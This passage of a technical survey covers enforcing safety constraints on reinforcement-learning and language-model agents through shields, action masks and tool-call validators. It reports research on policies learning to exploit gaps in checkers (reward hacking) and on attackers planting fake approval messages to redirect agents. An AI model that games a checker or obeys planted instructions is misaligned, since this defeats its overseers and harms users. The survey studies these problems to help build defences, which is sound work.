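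More data makes the shield less strict. With 100 failures in 1,000 attempts, the upper end of the interval falls to 12.0% and the worst-case risk of charging drops to 0.014, within the tolerance of 0.02. With only 100 attempts, no shield could meet that tolerance from this state. In one of the Pacman tasks, small samples likewise left the intervals too wide to build a shield.

The experiments covered variants of three simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Shields based on simple estimates often missed the safety target when samples were few or moderate. The robust shields met it, though their rewards were lower at first and improved as the data grew. Each safety test used only 15 episodes, so these results are a weak check on the exact percentages, and the proof is stronger evidence.

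The method also requires samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took their samples from a simulator. Samples alone cannot prove that an outcome never happens, so the engineer must also know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each.

### Shields with a backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy solely to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below the step's budget εₜ, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

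The step budgets add up to at most the total tolerated risk ε. For runs of T steps, each budget can be ε/T. For endless runs, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²), where π is the number 3.14…, because these budgets add up to exactly ε. By their theorem, the total risk then stays within ε for any task policy if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε.

This starting condition is too weak. Suppose ε is 10% and the backup policy cannot avoid a 9% risk in the first step. If a later step has a budget of 5%, the shield can allow an action with a 4% risk there, and the total risk becomes 1 − 0.91 × 0.96 = 12.6%. The bound holds if the backup policy's initial risk is below the first step's budget.

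The guarantee also depends on how the system estimates risk. With known transition probabilities, it applies from the first step of training. With probabilities estimated from experience, it applies with high confidence once the agent has visited every pair of state and action often enough. The required number of visits is of the order of

(H/ε′)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ),

where H is the number of steps within which unsafe actions reveal themselves, ε′ is the permitted error in the risk, |S| and |A| count the states and actions, and δ here is the permitted chance that the estimates are wrong. For the battery's 144 states, with H = 3 and ε′ = 0.01, the first two factors alone come to about 13 million visits per pair. The third version learns the risk directly without estimating the probabilities, and its guarantee applies only once learning has converged. *ProSh* has a similar dependence, since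 its bound is only as good as its learned estimate of future cost.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the version with known probabilities to ProbShield, which divides a risk budget among the next states. Their agent scored higher in all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. They attribute this to ProbShield's larger set of choices, which makes training harder. In a media-streaming task, their agent was safe in 95.1% of runs against a target of 96%, a shortfall equal to the reported error of 0.9 percentage points.

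### Rules about the past

Some rules depend on what has already happened, such as "inspect a tool before using it". Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), write one formula per action that looks back over the run, and the mask allows the action when its formula is true. The main operators are "previously" and "since". A rule that the agent may use a tool only if it has inspected it and nobody has dropped it in the meantime becomes

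use: (not dropped) since inspected.

The program needs to store only one yes/no value for each part of this formula to evaluate it, however long the run. This is because "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true one step earlier. The policy should also receive these values as inputs, because two situations that otherwise look the same may allow different actions. Varricchione and colleagues prove that with these inputs, ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best policy that obeys the mask.

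In one test, a robot served drinks and snacks at a party. It could not tell children from adults or remember whom it had served. The mask kept it from giving alcohol to children or serving anyone a second drink or snack. Without a mask, an agent that received extra reward for following the rules broke them a median of 164.5 times during training. In another test, a boat earned points at checkpoints and could collect more points by going back and forth over the same checkpoint. A mask that allowed only moves in the right order made it complete its laps.

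Given the same information, these masks can express every restriction that a classical shield can. But the engineer has to work out the look-ahead by hand, and the method assumes that some action is always available. Varricchione and colleagues illustrate the method with a water tank from Alshiekh and colleagues. The tank's level must stay strictly between 0 and 100 litres, the open valve adds up to 2 litres a second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Their formula allows "open" only at 93 litres or less, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

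As printed, the formula can leave the agent with no allowed action if "open" and "close" are the only actions. A valve that opens at 93 litres may bring the level to 95 a second later. The mask then forbids "open" because the level is above 93, and it forbids "close" because the valve has been open for only one second. The formula needs a separate limit of 97 litres for keeping the valve open. Solving the game would have exposed this error.

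### MENTOR: a shield for tool calls

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) combines memory and look-ahead in a shield for language-model agents that use software tools. The rules come from a written manual. In the paper's running example, the manual for booking business trips requires the agent to check the distance before any booking, forbids flights shorter than 500 km, and allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

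| Part of the system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Rules in temporal logic and limits on arguments | Language model, once per manual |
| Test runs marked as compliant or not | Language model, once per manual |
| Comparison of the rules with the test runs | Ordinary code |
| Game, with unsafe and useful calls marked in each state | Computed from the temporal rules |
| Facts in the task and in free-text tool replies | Language model, during use |
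| Decision on each call | Ordinary code |
| Suggested replacement arguments | Z3, the SMT solver |

When the rules conflict with a test run, one language model either revises the rules or disputes how the run was marked, and another reviews any objection. Agreement between the rules and the test runs is evidence that the rules match the manual, but Anand and colleagues point out that it is not proof.

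The game's states record which requirements are still open. In each state, the program marks calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks calls that bring the task closer to completion. The system tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

Suppose the user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. If the agent tries to book a train first, the shield blocks the call, quotes the manual and suggests a distance check. The check returns 700 km, so flights are permitted. The agent then tries to book business class, which the game permits but the limit on arguments forbids. The solver keeps the route and suggests economy class instead. Until a booking succeeds, the shield also refuses the call that ends the task, though in one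 benchmark it stops enforcing this restriction after 25 calls.

The look-ahead covers the choice of tool but not the tool's arguments, which the solver checks only for the current call. If a manual limited the total price of a trip, an expensive flight could pass the check and leave too little money for a required hotel.

The shield can send its decision to the agent as text alone, or it can also change the probabilities of word fragments while the agent writes a call. The second version sets a fragment's probability to zero if it can lead only to unsafe calls, and raises the probability of useful calls by more each time the agent ignores them. The shield still checks the finished call, because arguments that are acceptable separately can form a forbidden combination.

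Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. The table shows some of their results.

| Agent and tasks | No shield | Text | Changed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, bank | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, healthcare | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 34% | 61% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, retail | 23% | 26% | not tested |

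The gains were largest for weak agents, although the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 was within the statistical error. Text usually worked better than changed probabilities, but on another benchmark it sometimes failed to help Llama 3.1, which did better with changed probabilities.

The suggestions probably account for much of the benefit. In a flight task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five runs the agent booked no flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row because it misread the manual.

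Many tasks still failed with the shield, and the success rates do not distinguish unfinished work from violations that the generated rules missed. The quality of the rules matters, since results dropped when models weaker than Claude Opus 5 translated the manual. The model that extracts facts during use matters too. Small open models extracted facts poorly at first, but a 4-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4.1-mini after training on examples from a single domain.

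## What enforcement guarantees, premise by premise

Like MENTOR, every mask, validator, schema or shield depends on accurate rules and accurate facts. The claim that an enforced policy never violates its constraints rests on five premises:

1. The written rule matches what the operators meant.
2. The code implements the written rule.
3. The code receives the true state.
4. At least one action is always allowed.
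5. Every action passes through the code before it reaches the environment.

If all five premises hold, no step of a run breaks a constraint. An allowed action exists at every step, so the system can always find something to execute. Every action it executes has passed the code's check, which uses the true state and agrees with the written rule, and the rule agrees with the operators' intention. This argument doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities, so it holds equally for an untrained network and for one that would sell the building's reserve every evening without enforcement.

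Each premise is necessary, because a single failure is enough to leave the battery short at 18:00.

| Premise that fails | How the battery ends up below 6 kWh |
|---|---|
| Rule matches the intention | The language model wrote 4 kWh instead of 6 kWh |
| Code implements the rule | The code checks the level before the action, not after it |
| Code receives the true state | The sensor reads 10 kWh when the battery holds 8 kWh |
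| An allowed action exists | The battery holds 2 kWh at 17:00 |
| Every action passes the code | A maintenance app sends orders straight to the battery |

The second premise is stronger than necessary. Only false accepts let violations through directly. A false reject threatens safety only if it blocks the last remaining allowed action.

The chance of a violation over some period is at most the sum of the chances that each premise fails in that period. A solver proof can reduce the code's share of this sum to zero, but if there is a 10% chance that the rule is wrong, the bound is still at least 10%.

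### From the operators' words to a formal rule

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, measured how much one added sentence complicates the translation into formal language. They used two puzzles: BlocksWorld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and CoinCollector, in which an agent searches a house for a coin. For each puzzle they wrote 100 constraints, such as a rule that moving the red block requires moving the yellow one next. A language model translated the puzzle and the constraint, a solver used the translation to find a plan, and the researchers checked the plan against a correct version written by hand. The table shows the share of correct plans without and with the constraint.

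| Formal language and puzzle | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL, a planning language, BlocksWorld | 97% → 60% | 69% → 40% |
| PDDL, constraint added in a separate edit, BlocksWorld | 97% → 74% | 75% → 42% |
| Code for the solver Z3, BlocksWorld | 42% → 24% | 2% → 0% |
| Temporal logic, part of CoinCollector | 97% → 36% | 100% → 44% |

Some of these failures would be harmless, because a rule with a syntax error doesn't run and somebody notices. But when the models could use error messages to correct their code, most remaining errors were semantic. For Gemini 3 Flash with separate edits, the corrections raised the share of correct plans only from 74% to 76%.

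Newer models rarely get the syntax wrong. In *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules on software agents through the operating system, GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies into rules. All of them compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. A fixed template can even guarantee valid syntax, as in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). The paper also proves a limit on such templates:

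P(correct) = P(E) · P(correct | E) ≤ P(E),

where E means that the template can express the intended formula. If 20% of an operator's rules compare quantities and the template has no way to do that, the translator cannot exceed 80% accuracy, however good its language model is.

Valid syntax contributes little to accuracy. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) had a language model translate 714 sentences about who may access what into access rules. The output matched the reference exactly for 44.1% of the sentences, and for 44.5% when a grammar forced the model to write valid output. Exact matching is strict, so some of the mismatches may not matter. The researchers then loaded the rules into an enforcement program, which gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests. The expected answers came from the same rules, so this result shows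 that the program enforced the rules as written, whether or not they were correct. The program also cannot check conditions, so conditional permissions became permanent, and 98 of 715 permissions gave people more access than the policy intended.

The strongest recent models do much better on at least one related task. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate statements from mathematics textbooks into the language of the Lean proof checker. An automated judge rejected 25 of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 29 of Claude Opus 5.5's, but a review classified only 1 and 3 of these as translation errors, or about 0.5% and 1.4% of all the outputs that compiled. The true error rates may be higher, since nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the textbooks may have been in both models' training data. Textbook statements are also more precise than most operating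 manuals, and even a better model may still need clarification when a sentence is ambiguous. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites 86.1% accuracy for translation into temporal logic when the system could ask for clarification, and 44.4% when it could not.

*NOMOS*, which compiles written policies into validators for tool calls, gives an example of a misread policy. A telecom company's policy required its agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The language model turned this into a rule against sending a payment request while the bill was overdue.

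| Bill | Policy | Generated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue | Request allowed | Request blocked |
| Not overdue | Request forbidden | Request allowed |

The rule is wrong in both cases, although it names the right tool and condition. It passes a syntax check, and a solver could prove that the code implements it. The researchers found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have wrongly blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. If the language model had instead dropped the condition and allowed every request, the replay would not have revealed the mistake.

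Omissions are hard to find. With the validators from *NOMOS*, the share of an online shop agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 concerned two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One of these clauses limits where a refund may go. The researchers' hand-written checker had covered both clauses incompletely, so until they corrected it, the measured violation rate with the validators was only 3.3%.

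A single missing rule can affect many decisions. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built an artificial access policy with 124,416 possible situations and removed one rule at a time. Removing the most influential rule changed the decision in 10.1% of situations, and removing the least influential changed it in 2.3%. They could count these errors because they had the complete policy for comparison.

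Operators who start from a written manual have no such reference. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines a correct translation as one that agrees with the original text on every decision, and notes that nobody can check this directly because the text is ambiguous. An independent formal version would help, but someone would have to translate that too. *interwhen* (2026) therefore leaves people to check the specification against the policy, as VeriGuard does, even when a Lean proof shows that the generated code meets the specification.

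### What clean tests prove about the code

Without a proof, the evidence that the code implements the rule comes from tests. Suppose an engineer compares the code's decisions with correct answers on 10,000 independent steps and finds no error. If the true error rate per step is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

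p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03% per step.

A higher error rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. But at exactly this rate, the chance of at least one error in the next 1,000 steps is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

For a battery that acts once an hour, 10,000 steps take almost 14 months and the next 1,000 take about six weeks. Lowering the 26% to 1% would take about 298,000 clean steps, or 34 years of hourly decisions. A simulator can run that many steps quickly, but it must supply realistic states, and the engineer needs a reliable source of correct answers.

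The calculation assumes independent steps, but consecutive steps are usually similar. If a battery goes through the same routine every day, its 10,000 steps might consist of 100 situations that each occur 100 times. Repeating a situation adds no information about a deterministic validator, so the test amounts to 100 independent checks. These only bound the error rate at about 3% per new situation. If each of AutoHarness's ten clean test runs per game counts as one check, those runs are also weak evidence, because the upper bound on the error rate for any one game is 26% per run.

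The bound also applies only to the mix of states and actions in the test. Suppose the validator has one flaw, which the tested policy triggers once in 100,000 steps. A test of 10,000 steps will miss it nine times out of ten. If a retrained policy then triggers the flaw every evening, the same validator's error rate rises to one in 24 steps.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a shift of this kind in learned safety filters for robots. Such a filter learns mostly from the actions of a cautious safety policy, which may never pick up a bag. In operation, it has to evaluate the actions of a policy that picks up bags and drags them across a table. Those actions were probably absent from its training data.

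### How training finds the gaps in a check

Training can cause such a shift because it favours the highest-reward actions that the check allows. Suppose a language model wrote the battery's reserve check so that it applies only when less than 8 kWh is stored. At 17:00 with exactly 8 kWh, the validator then accepts "discharge 4". When power is expensive, this earns more than any permitted sale, so training raises the action's probability. Training also makes the policy more likely to reach 17:00 with 8 kWh rather than 10 kWh, since the battery can then sell the same 4 kWh after buying 2 kWh less. As a result, the policy can go from hitting this gap occasionally before training to hitting it daily.

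This happens only if the false accept pays, so gaps in safety rules are more dangerous than gaps in feasibility rules.

Most of the evidence comes from a related setting in which an automatic checker decides which answers earn a reward, rather than blocking answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

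Their analysis shows when this happens. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of errors among these. Let s(G), s(H) and s(N) be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to change to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. If the checker accepts every correct answer, training changes the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers at the rate

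d/dt log(p(H) / p(G)) = p(1 − p) [ (s(H) − s(G)) · (s(G) − s(N)) + q |s(H) − s(G)|² ].

In the simplest case, there is one answer of each type and each has a separate score. The bracket is then 2q − 1, so errors gain on correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers. In a network with shared parameters, an update that favours correct answers can favour errors even more, so errors can gain from a smaller starting share. In one of the paper's simulations, errors started at 30% of accepted answers and their share grew, while correctness first rose and then fell. When errors started at 10%, correctness improved.

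Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot reveal the problem, because the checker gives the same rewards whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. Likewise, a log of the battery's orders and the validator's answers cannot reveal a false accept unless it also includes an independent measurement, such as the stored energy at 18:00. Independently checking a sample can be enough to correct the training. In the digit task, checking a random quarter of the accepted answers and using the results in training raised correctness to 95.2%.

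A checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors harm training. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas false accepts that the model can learn to trigger can ruin it. In one study, a model trained with the wrong reward on 40% of its questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

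How widely a mistake applies also matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the rate of false accepts fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Models exploited errors more when more prompts shared them. Two corrections that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. An engineer who can fix only some of a validator's gaps should therefore start with those that a policy can use in many states.

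Errors can also become more frequent during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria. The rate at which it wrongly gave credit began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points as the answering model trained.

There is less direct evidence for validators that block actions. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) trained agents under a learned shield and suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the reward-seeking policy was working against the shield. The same mechanism applies whenever exploiting a gap increases reward, so engineers should repeat their tests on the states and actions that the trained policy produces.

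### Masks that depend on a learned reading of the state

A correct rule in correct code can still allow a forbidden action if the code receives the wrong state. A safety margin can prevent this when the state is a single number. If the battery's sensor may be off by up to 0.5 kWh, the validator can require a reading of at least 6.5 kWh after the action to guarantee that at least 6 kWh remains. A margin doesn't help if the state is an image and the code has to recognise what is in it.

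In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) train an agent to read such states and mask its own actions. In Visual Sudoku, the agent sees an image of handwritten digits and fills in one cell at a time. It is given the rules in symbolic form, for instance that it may write a 1 only if the same row and column contain no other 1, but it has to learn which digits the image shows.

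A neural network turns the image into the parameters of a logical circuit, which assigns a probability to each possible reading of the board. The circuit gives zero probability to readings that break the game's rules, such as two digits in one cell. The system takes the most probable reading, checks each action's precondition against it and masks the actions that fail. Nobody labels the digits for training. After each move the system learns only whether the move broke a rule, and it adjusts the network so that

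P(a allowed | s) = Σ P(m | s), summed over the readings m in which action a is allowed,

is high for legal moves and low for illegal ones.

The researchers tested the system, called NSAM, on 16 tasks, with five training runs per task. The table shows the share of episodes with at least one violation for some of these tasks. PPO ran without a mask, and PLPG learns a soft mask that makes forbidden actions less likely.

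| Task | PPO | PPO with a tuned penalty | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 2 × 2 | 14.9% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Eight queens on a chessboard | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 1.1% |
| Visual Sudoku, 2 × 2 | 60.0% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Visual Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

Across the 16 tasks, NSAM's violation rates ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%. They were higher early in training, when the network could not yet read the states reliably. The preconditions were exact throughout, so the remaining violations must come from misread states. The circuit rules out impossible boards, but misreading a 7 as a 1 can still produce a possible board.

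NSAM also treats its most probable reading as certain, even if that reading has a probability of only 60%. A stricter version could allow an action only when P(a allowed | s) is above 99.9%, but it would wrongly reject more actions. It would still depend on how accurate the network's probabilities are.

Language-model agents have a similar problem when the validator takes its facts from the conversation. An attacker can plant a message saying that the user has approved a transfer. The validators in *NOMOS* therefore take facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. In a simulated bank, such planted messages never got money to the attacker's account. The attackers in this test did not tamper with the tool results, which the validators accept as true.

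### No allowed action, and actions that skip the check

*NOMOS* also describes a case in which the agent had no allowed action left. A shop's policy told the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of each conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. A check of each rule on its own found and repaired the error, but such a check can miss two rules that block each other's tools. The shop's agent would have been useless but harmless, because a chat agent can safely do nothing, whereas a battery that is short of its reserve at 17:00 cannot. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) includes a default policy for when the shield allows no action, but the default action then runs without the shield's approval. A shield that is computed backward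 avoids such states if its model is correct.

The most obvious way for actions to skip the check is for someone to switch it off. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with or without a shield each played 1,000 games without one. The agent trained without a shield did better than all those trained with one, even the ones that had lost 100 points for every blocked action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* had already warned that unsafe actions can remain in the learned policy, so the shield has to stay active after training.

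### Harm that breaks no rule

Even if all five premises hold, the guarantee covers only what the constraints forbid. In the simulated bank, the policy allowed payments to anyone the account holder had paid before. The validators blocked every transfer to the attacker, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the money to one of these earlier payees instead. The account holder still lost the money, even though the agent had broken no rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also acknowledges that an unsafe action will go ahead if the policy permits it.

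The agent can also pursue the wrong objective within the rules. Suppose the battery's owner wants a profit, but the reward counts only income from sales, not the cost of buying electricity. The policy then learns to trade as much as it can. If it buys 2 kWh at 0.40 euros per kWh and sells them an hour later at 0.30 euros per kWh, it earns a reward of 0.60 while the owner loses 0.20 euros. It can repeat this many times a day and still have 6 kWh at 18:00, and the validator will approve every order.

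## Exploration under rules that are too strict or that change

A rule can also cost the battery's owner money by blocking too much. Suppose the battery must hold 6 kWh in reserve at 18:00, and a language model mistakenly writes the rule as "never below 6 kWh". The building always has its reserve, but the agent can use only 4 of the battery's 10 kWh.

If power costs 0.40 euros per kWh between 07:00 and 10:00 and 0.15 euros for the rest of the day, the correct rule lets the agent sell 10 kWh from a full battery in the morning, buy them back by 15:00 and earn 2.50 euros. The misread rule lets it sell and buy back only 4 kWh, which earns 1.00 euro.

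This loss doesn't show up in the violation log, which stays empty, or in the reward, which rises during training and levels off at 1.00 euro a day. That looks like successful learning, and in a sense it is, because the agent cannot earn more under this rule. Replaying the log of the agent's actions doesn't show the loss either, because every action in it has already passed the rule.

When its actions are restricted, the agent spends less time on useless ones, but it also collects no data on blocked actions that would have been good. With six energy levels, the battery has 20 physically possible combinations of level and action each hour, and the misread rule lets the agent try only 8 of them. The agent will probably settle on a policy sooner, but it never observes what happens at 0, 2 or 4 kWh.

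### Rules of thumb as masks

The first effect can outweigh the second even when a mask blocks possible actions. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested masks that enforce managers' rules of thumb in three business problems.

In one of them, a car factory rearranges incoming cars so that the paint shop changes colour less often. The agent either stores the next car in one of several lanes or sends out the front car of a lane. One mask blocks impossible moves, such as storing a car in a full lane. Two others force the agent to make moves that the paper describes as provably optimal, such as sending out a car that matches the current colour. A fourth makes the agent store a car behind one of the same colour, which is sensible but not proven optimal.

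With eight lanes of eight cars, agents with all four masks caused about half as many colour changes as agents with none, but with two lanes of two cars, the masks made almost no difference. In a medium-sized case, the agent without masks lost 10 points for every impossible move and needed 500,000 steps to reach a positive reward. The agent with the mask that blocked impossible moves earned positive rewards from the first episode.

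The agent could not solve another problem without a mask. A company has to keep its electricity demand below 1.24 units all day. It can switch off the air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, but only three times a day. The agent sees a forecast for the next 15 minutes and learns only at the end of the day whether it succeeded. The mask lets the agent switch off the air conditioning only when the forecast reaches a threshold. The table shows the share of 100 test days on which the agent succeeded after a million training steps.

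| Forecast error | No mask | Threshold 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

An untrained agent switches off about half the time, so it uses up its three chances in roughly an hour and a half. It then has none left for the peak and cannot succeed. This probably explains the zeros, because an agent that never succeeds gets no information about what success requires. At a threshold of 1.20, though, the mask itself largely determines when the agent switches off. Stappert and colleagues did not test a fixed rule that switches off at every forecast above 1.20, so it is unclear how much the learned policy adds.

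In the remaining problem, strict masks do harm. A shop orders stock that arrives several periods later, and it pays for every item it stores and every sale it loses. A common rule of thumb is to order enough to bring the stock, including orders on the way, up to a fixed level. One mask allows only orders within 10 items of that amount, and another allows only orders of at least that amount. The table gives the average cost per period, where storing one item costs 1.

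| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| 1 | Random | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.79 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.33 | 5.06 | 5.16 |
| 4 | Random | 8.31 | 7.93 | 8.11 |

When a lost sale costs no more than storing an item for one period, losing some sales can be cheaper than holding enough stock to prevent them. A mask that forces the agent to keep shelves full prevents this, and it raised costs by 16% when delivery times were random. When a lost sale costs four times as much, the rule of thumb behind the masks is closer to the best policy, and the masks lowered costs by 2.5 to 5%. The study seems to have trained one policy per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

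Whether these masks helped depended on a price that the masks don't include. The cost of the misread reserve rule also depends on prices that aren't in the rule. It costs 1.50 euros a day when power prices differ by 0.25 euros, and 0.30 euros a day when they differ by 0.05. In the two-target robot task with behaviour trees, agents sometimes did better without strict masks, so the masks seem to have kept them from better solutions there too.

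### CAMEL: a mask that expires

A rough rule is most useful early in training, when the policy has learned little, so one option is to remove it later. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this in *CAMEL* with three simulated walking robots.

An early version of Gemini 2.0 read a description of each robot's sensors and motors and wrote a controller in fewer than 100 lines of Python, which computes the force for each joint from fixed formulas. It wrote five candidates per robot, and human experts chose one after watching videos. The score alone would have been misleading, because a one-legged robot that stands still scores about 1,000, which can be higher than the score of one that hops forward and falls over.

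During training, the mask keeps each joint's force within 0.3 of the controller's advice, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the one-legged robot, which has three joints, this leaves about 3% of the possible actions (0.3³ = 0.027). The policy receives the two limits as inputs and chooses a point between them. At step t of T, the mask applies with probability

εₜ = max(1 − t / (0.2 T), 0).

The mask therefore applies at every step at the start of training, at half the steps after 10% of training, and never after 20%. When it doesn't apply, the policy receives the full range as its limits, so the policy learns to act both with and without the mask.

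The chosen controllers scored only 6% to 13% as high as fully trained policies. Even so, the four-legged robot learned about as well from their advice as from a fully trained policy's. The one-legged robot's results fell between those with a fully trained policy's advice and those with ordinary training. Gemini's controller only made the two-legged robot stand or lean over, and the agent did about as well as with no advice.

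Zhao and colleagues also tested random advice. Agents failed to learn when the mask based on this advice was permanent, but when the mask expired, their final performance was close to that of agents trained normally. The agents with the permanent mask also did not receive the limits as inputs, so the experiment cannot show whether this or the mask's permanence mattered more.

### Which masks may be relaxed

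CAMEL can remove its mask because the reward reflects whether the advice was good. If the robot walks better with more force than the controller suggests, it scores higher once the mask is gone, and training moves the policy away from the advice. If the reserve rule expired, training on the reward would not teach the agent to keep the reserve, because selling it earns more money.

Relaxing the mask even slightly allows rule violations. At 17:00 with 8 kWh stored, the policy from the first example chooses "discharge 4" with probability 0.61. If the mask applied only 95% of the time, a battery that reached this state every evening would break the reserve rule about 11 times a year. In a simulator, the same relaxation makes a walking robot fall a few times.

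Whether a mask can expire depends on the reason for the rule. A mask that encodes advice or a preference can expire. A safety mask can be lifted only in a simulator, and the operator has to restore it before the agent controls real equipment. In the misread reserve rule, the requirement at 18:00 is real and the rest is a mistake. Gradually lifting the whole rule would also remove the real requirement, so someone has to correct the rule instead.

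Some safety rules are strict only because data are scarce. An adaptive shield estimates risks from the agent's own experience and blocks less as the estimates improve. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that such a shield can prevent its own improvement, because it treats untried actions like actions known to be risky. The method therefore ignores the shield 5% of the time and takes a random action. Agents that explored using only actions the shield allowed missed better routes in two of five simulated tasks.

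These random actions can cause violations, so the method suits only operators who can tolerate some. But staying inside a cautious shield isn't always safer. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the shield kept agents on the first tolerable route they found because less explored routes looked riskier, though a safer one may have existed.

### Blocking moves that the model has already tried

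A mask can improve exploration by temporarily blocking good actions that the agent has already tried. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to train language models to play chess.

Their training algorithm samples eight answers to the same prompt and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r is the list of the eight rewards. If the model names the same move eight times, all the rewards are equal and it learns nothing about which move is better.

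Verbalised action masking (VAM) puts the mask in the prompt, which gives a chess position, the legal moves and a list of allowed moves. This list can initially include every legal move. The model receives a penalty for any answer outside the list. After eight answers, the program checks whether they include the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess program. If not, it deletes the moves the model has just tried from the list and asks again, for up to four rounds. The model trains on the answers from every round.

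Suppose the model chooses its most common move 90% of the time and the best move 1% of the time. Eight answers then have only an 8% chance of including the best move. If the program removes the most common move and the model keeps the relative probabilities of the others, the best move's probability rises to 10%, and the next eight answers have a 57% chance of including it. Over the two rounds, the chance of finding it is about 60%.

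The researchers trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 100,000 positions and tested them on 10,000 puzzles. Both models solved more puzzles when trained with VAM than when trained with the same algorithm alone, and the smaller model with VAM solved more than the larger one without it. In full games against Stockfish, models trained with VAM also made smaller mistakes on average. Training on a fixed set of positions worked better for puzzles, while training on positions from the model's own games worked better for full games.

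Part of the gain may come from the wording of VAM's prompt, which describes the allowed moves as a shortlist of often promising candidates and gives more advice on how to compare them than the baseline's prompt. VAM also does not enforce the rules, because the model can still name a forbidden move and receive the penalty. In the full games, Zhang and colleagues therefore still needed a validator, which gave the model up to three attempts at a legal move.

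VAM deletes a move only after the model has received a reward for it, and the move is available again the next time the position comes up. The misread reserve rule permanently blocks actions that the battery's agent has never tried.

### Rules edited during operation

Operators also change correct rules. A supervisor may close a warehouse corridor for repairs mid-shift, and retraining the policy would take too long. Stappert and colleagues suggest applying a new mask to the trained policy instead. *LiveSpec* (Khandelwal, Biswas and Sheth, 2026) presents a system for such edits.

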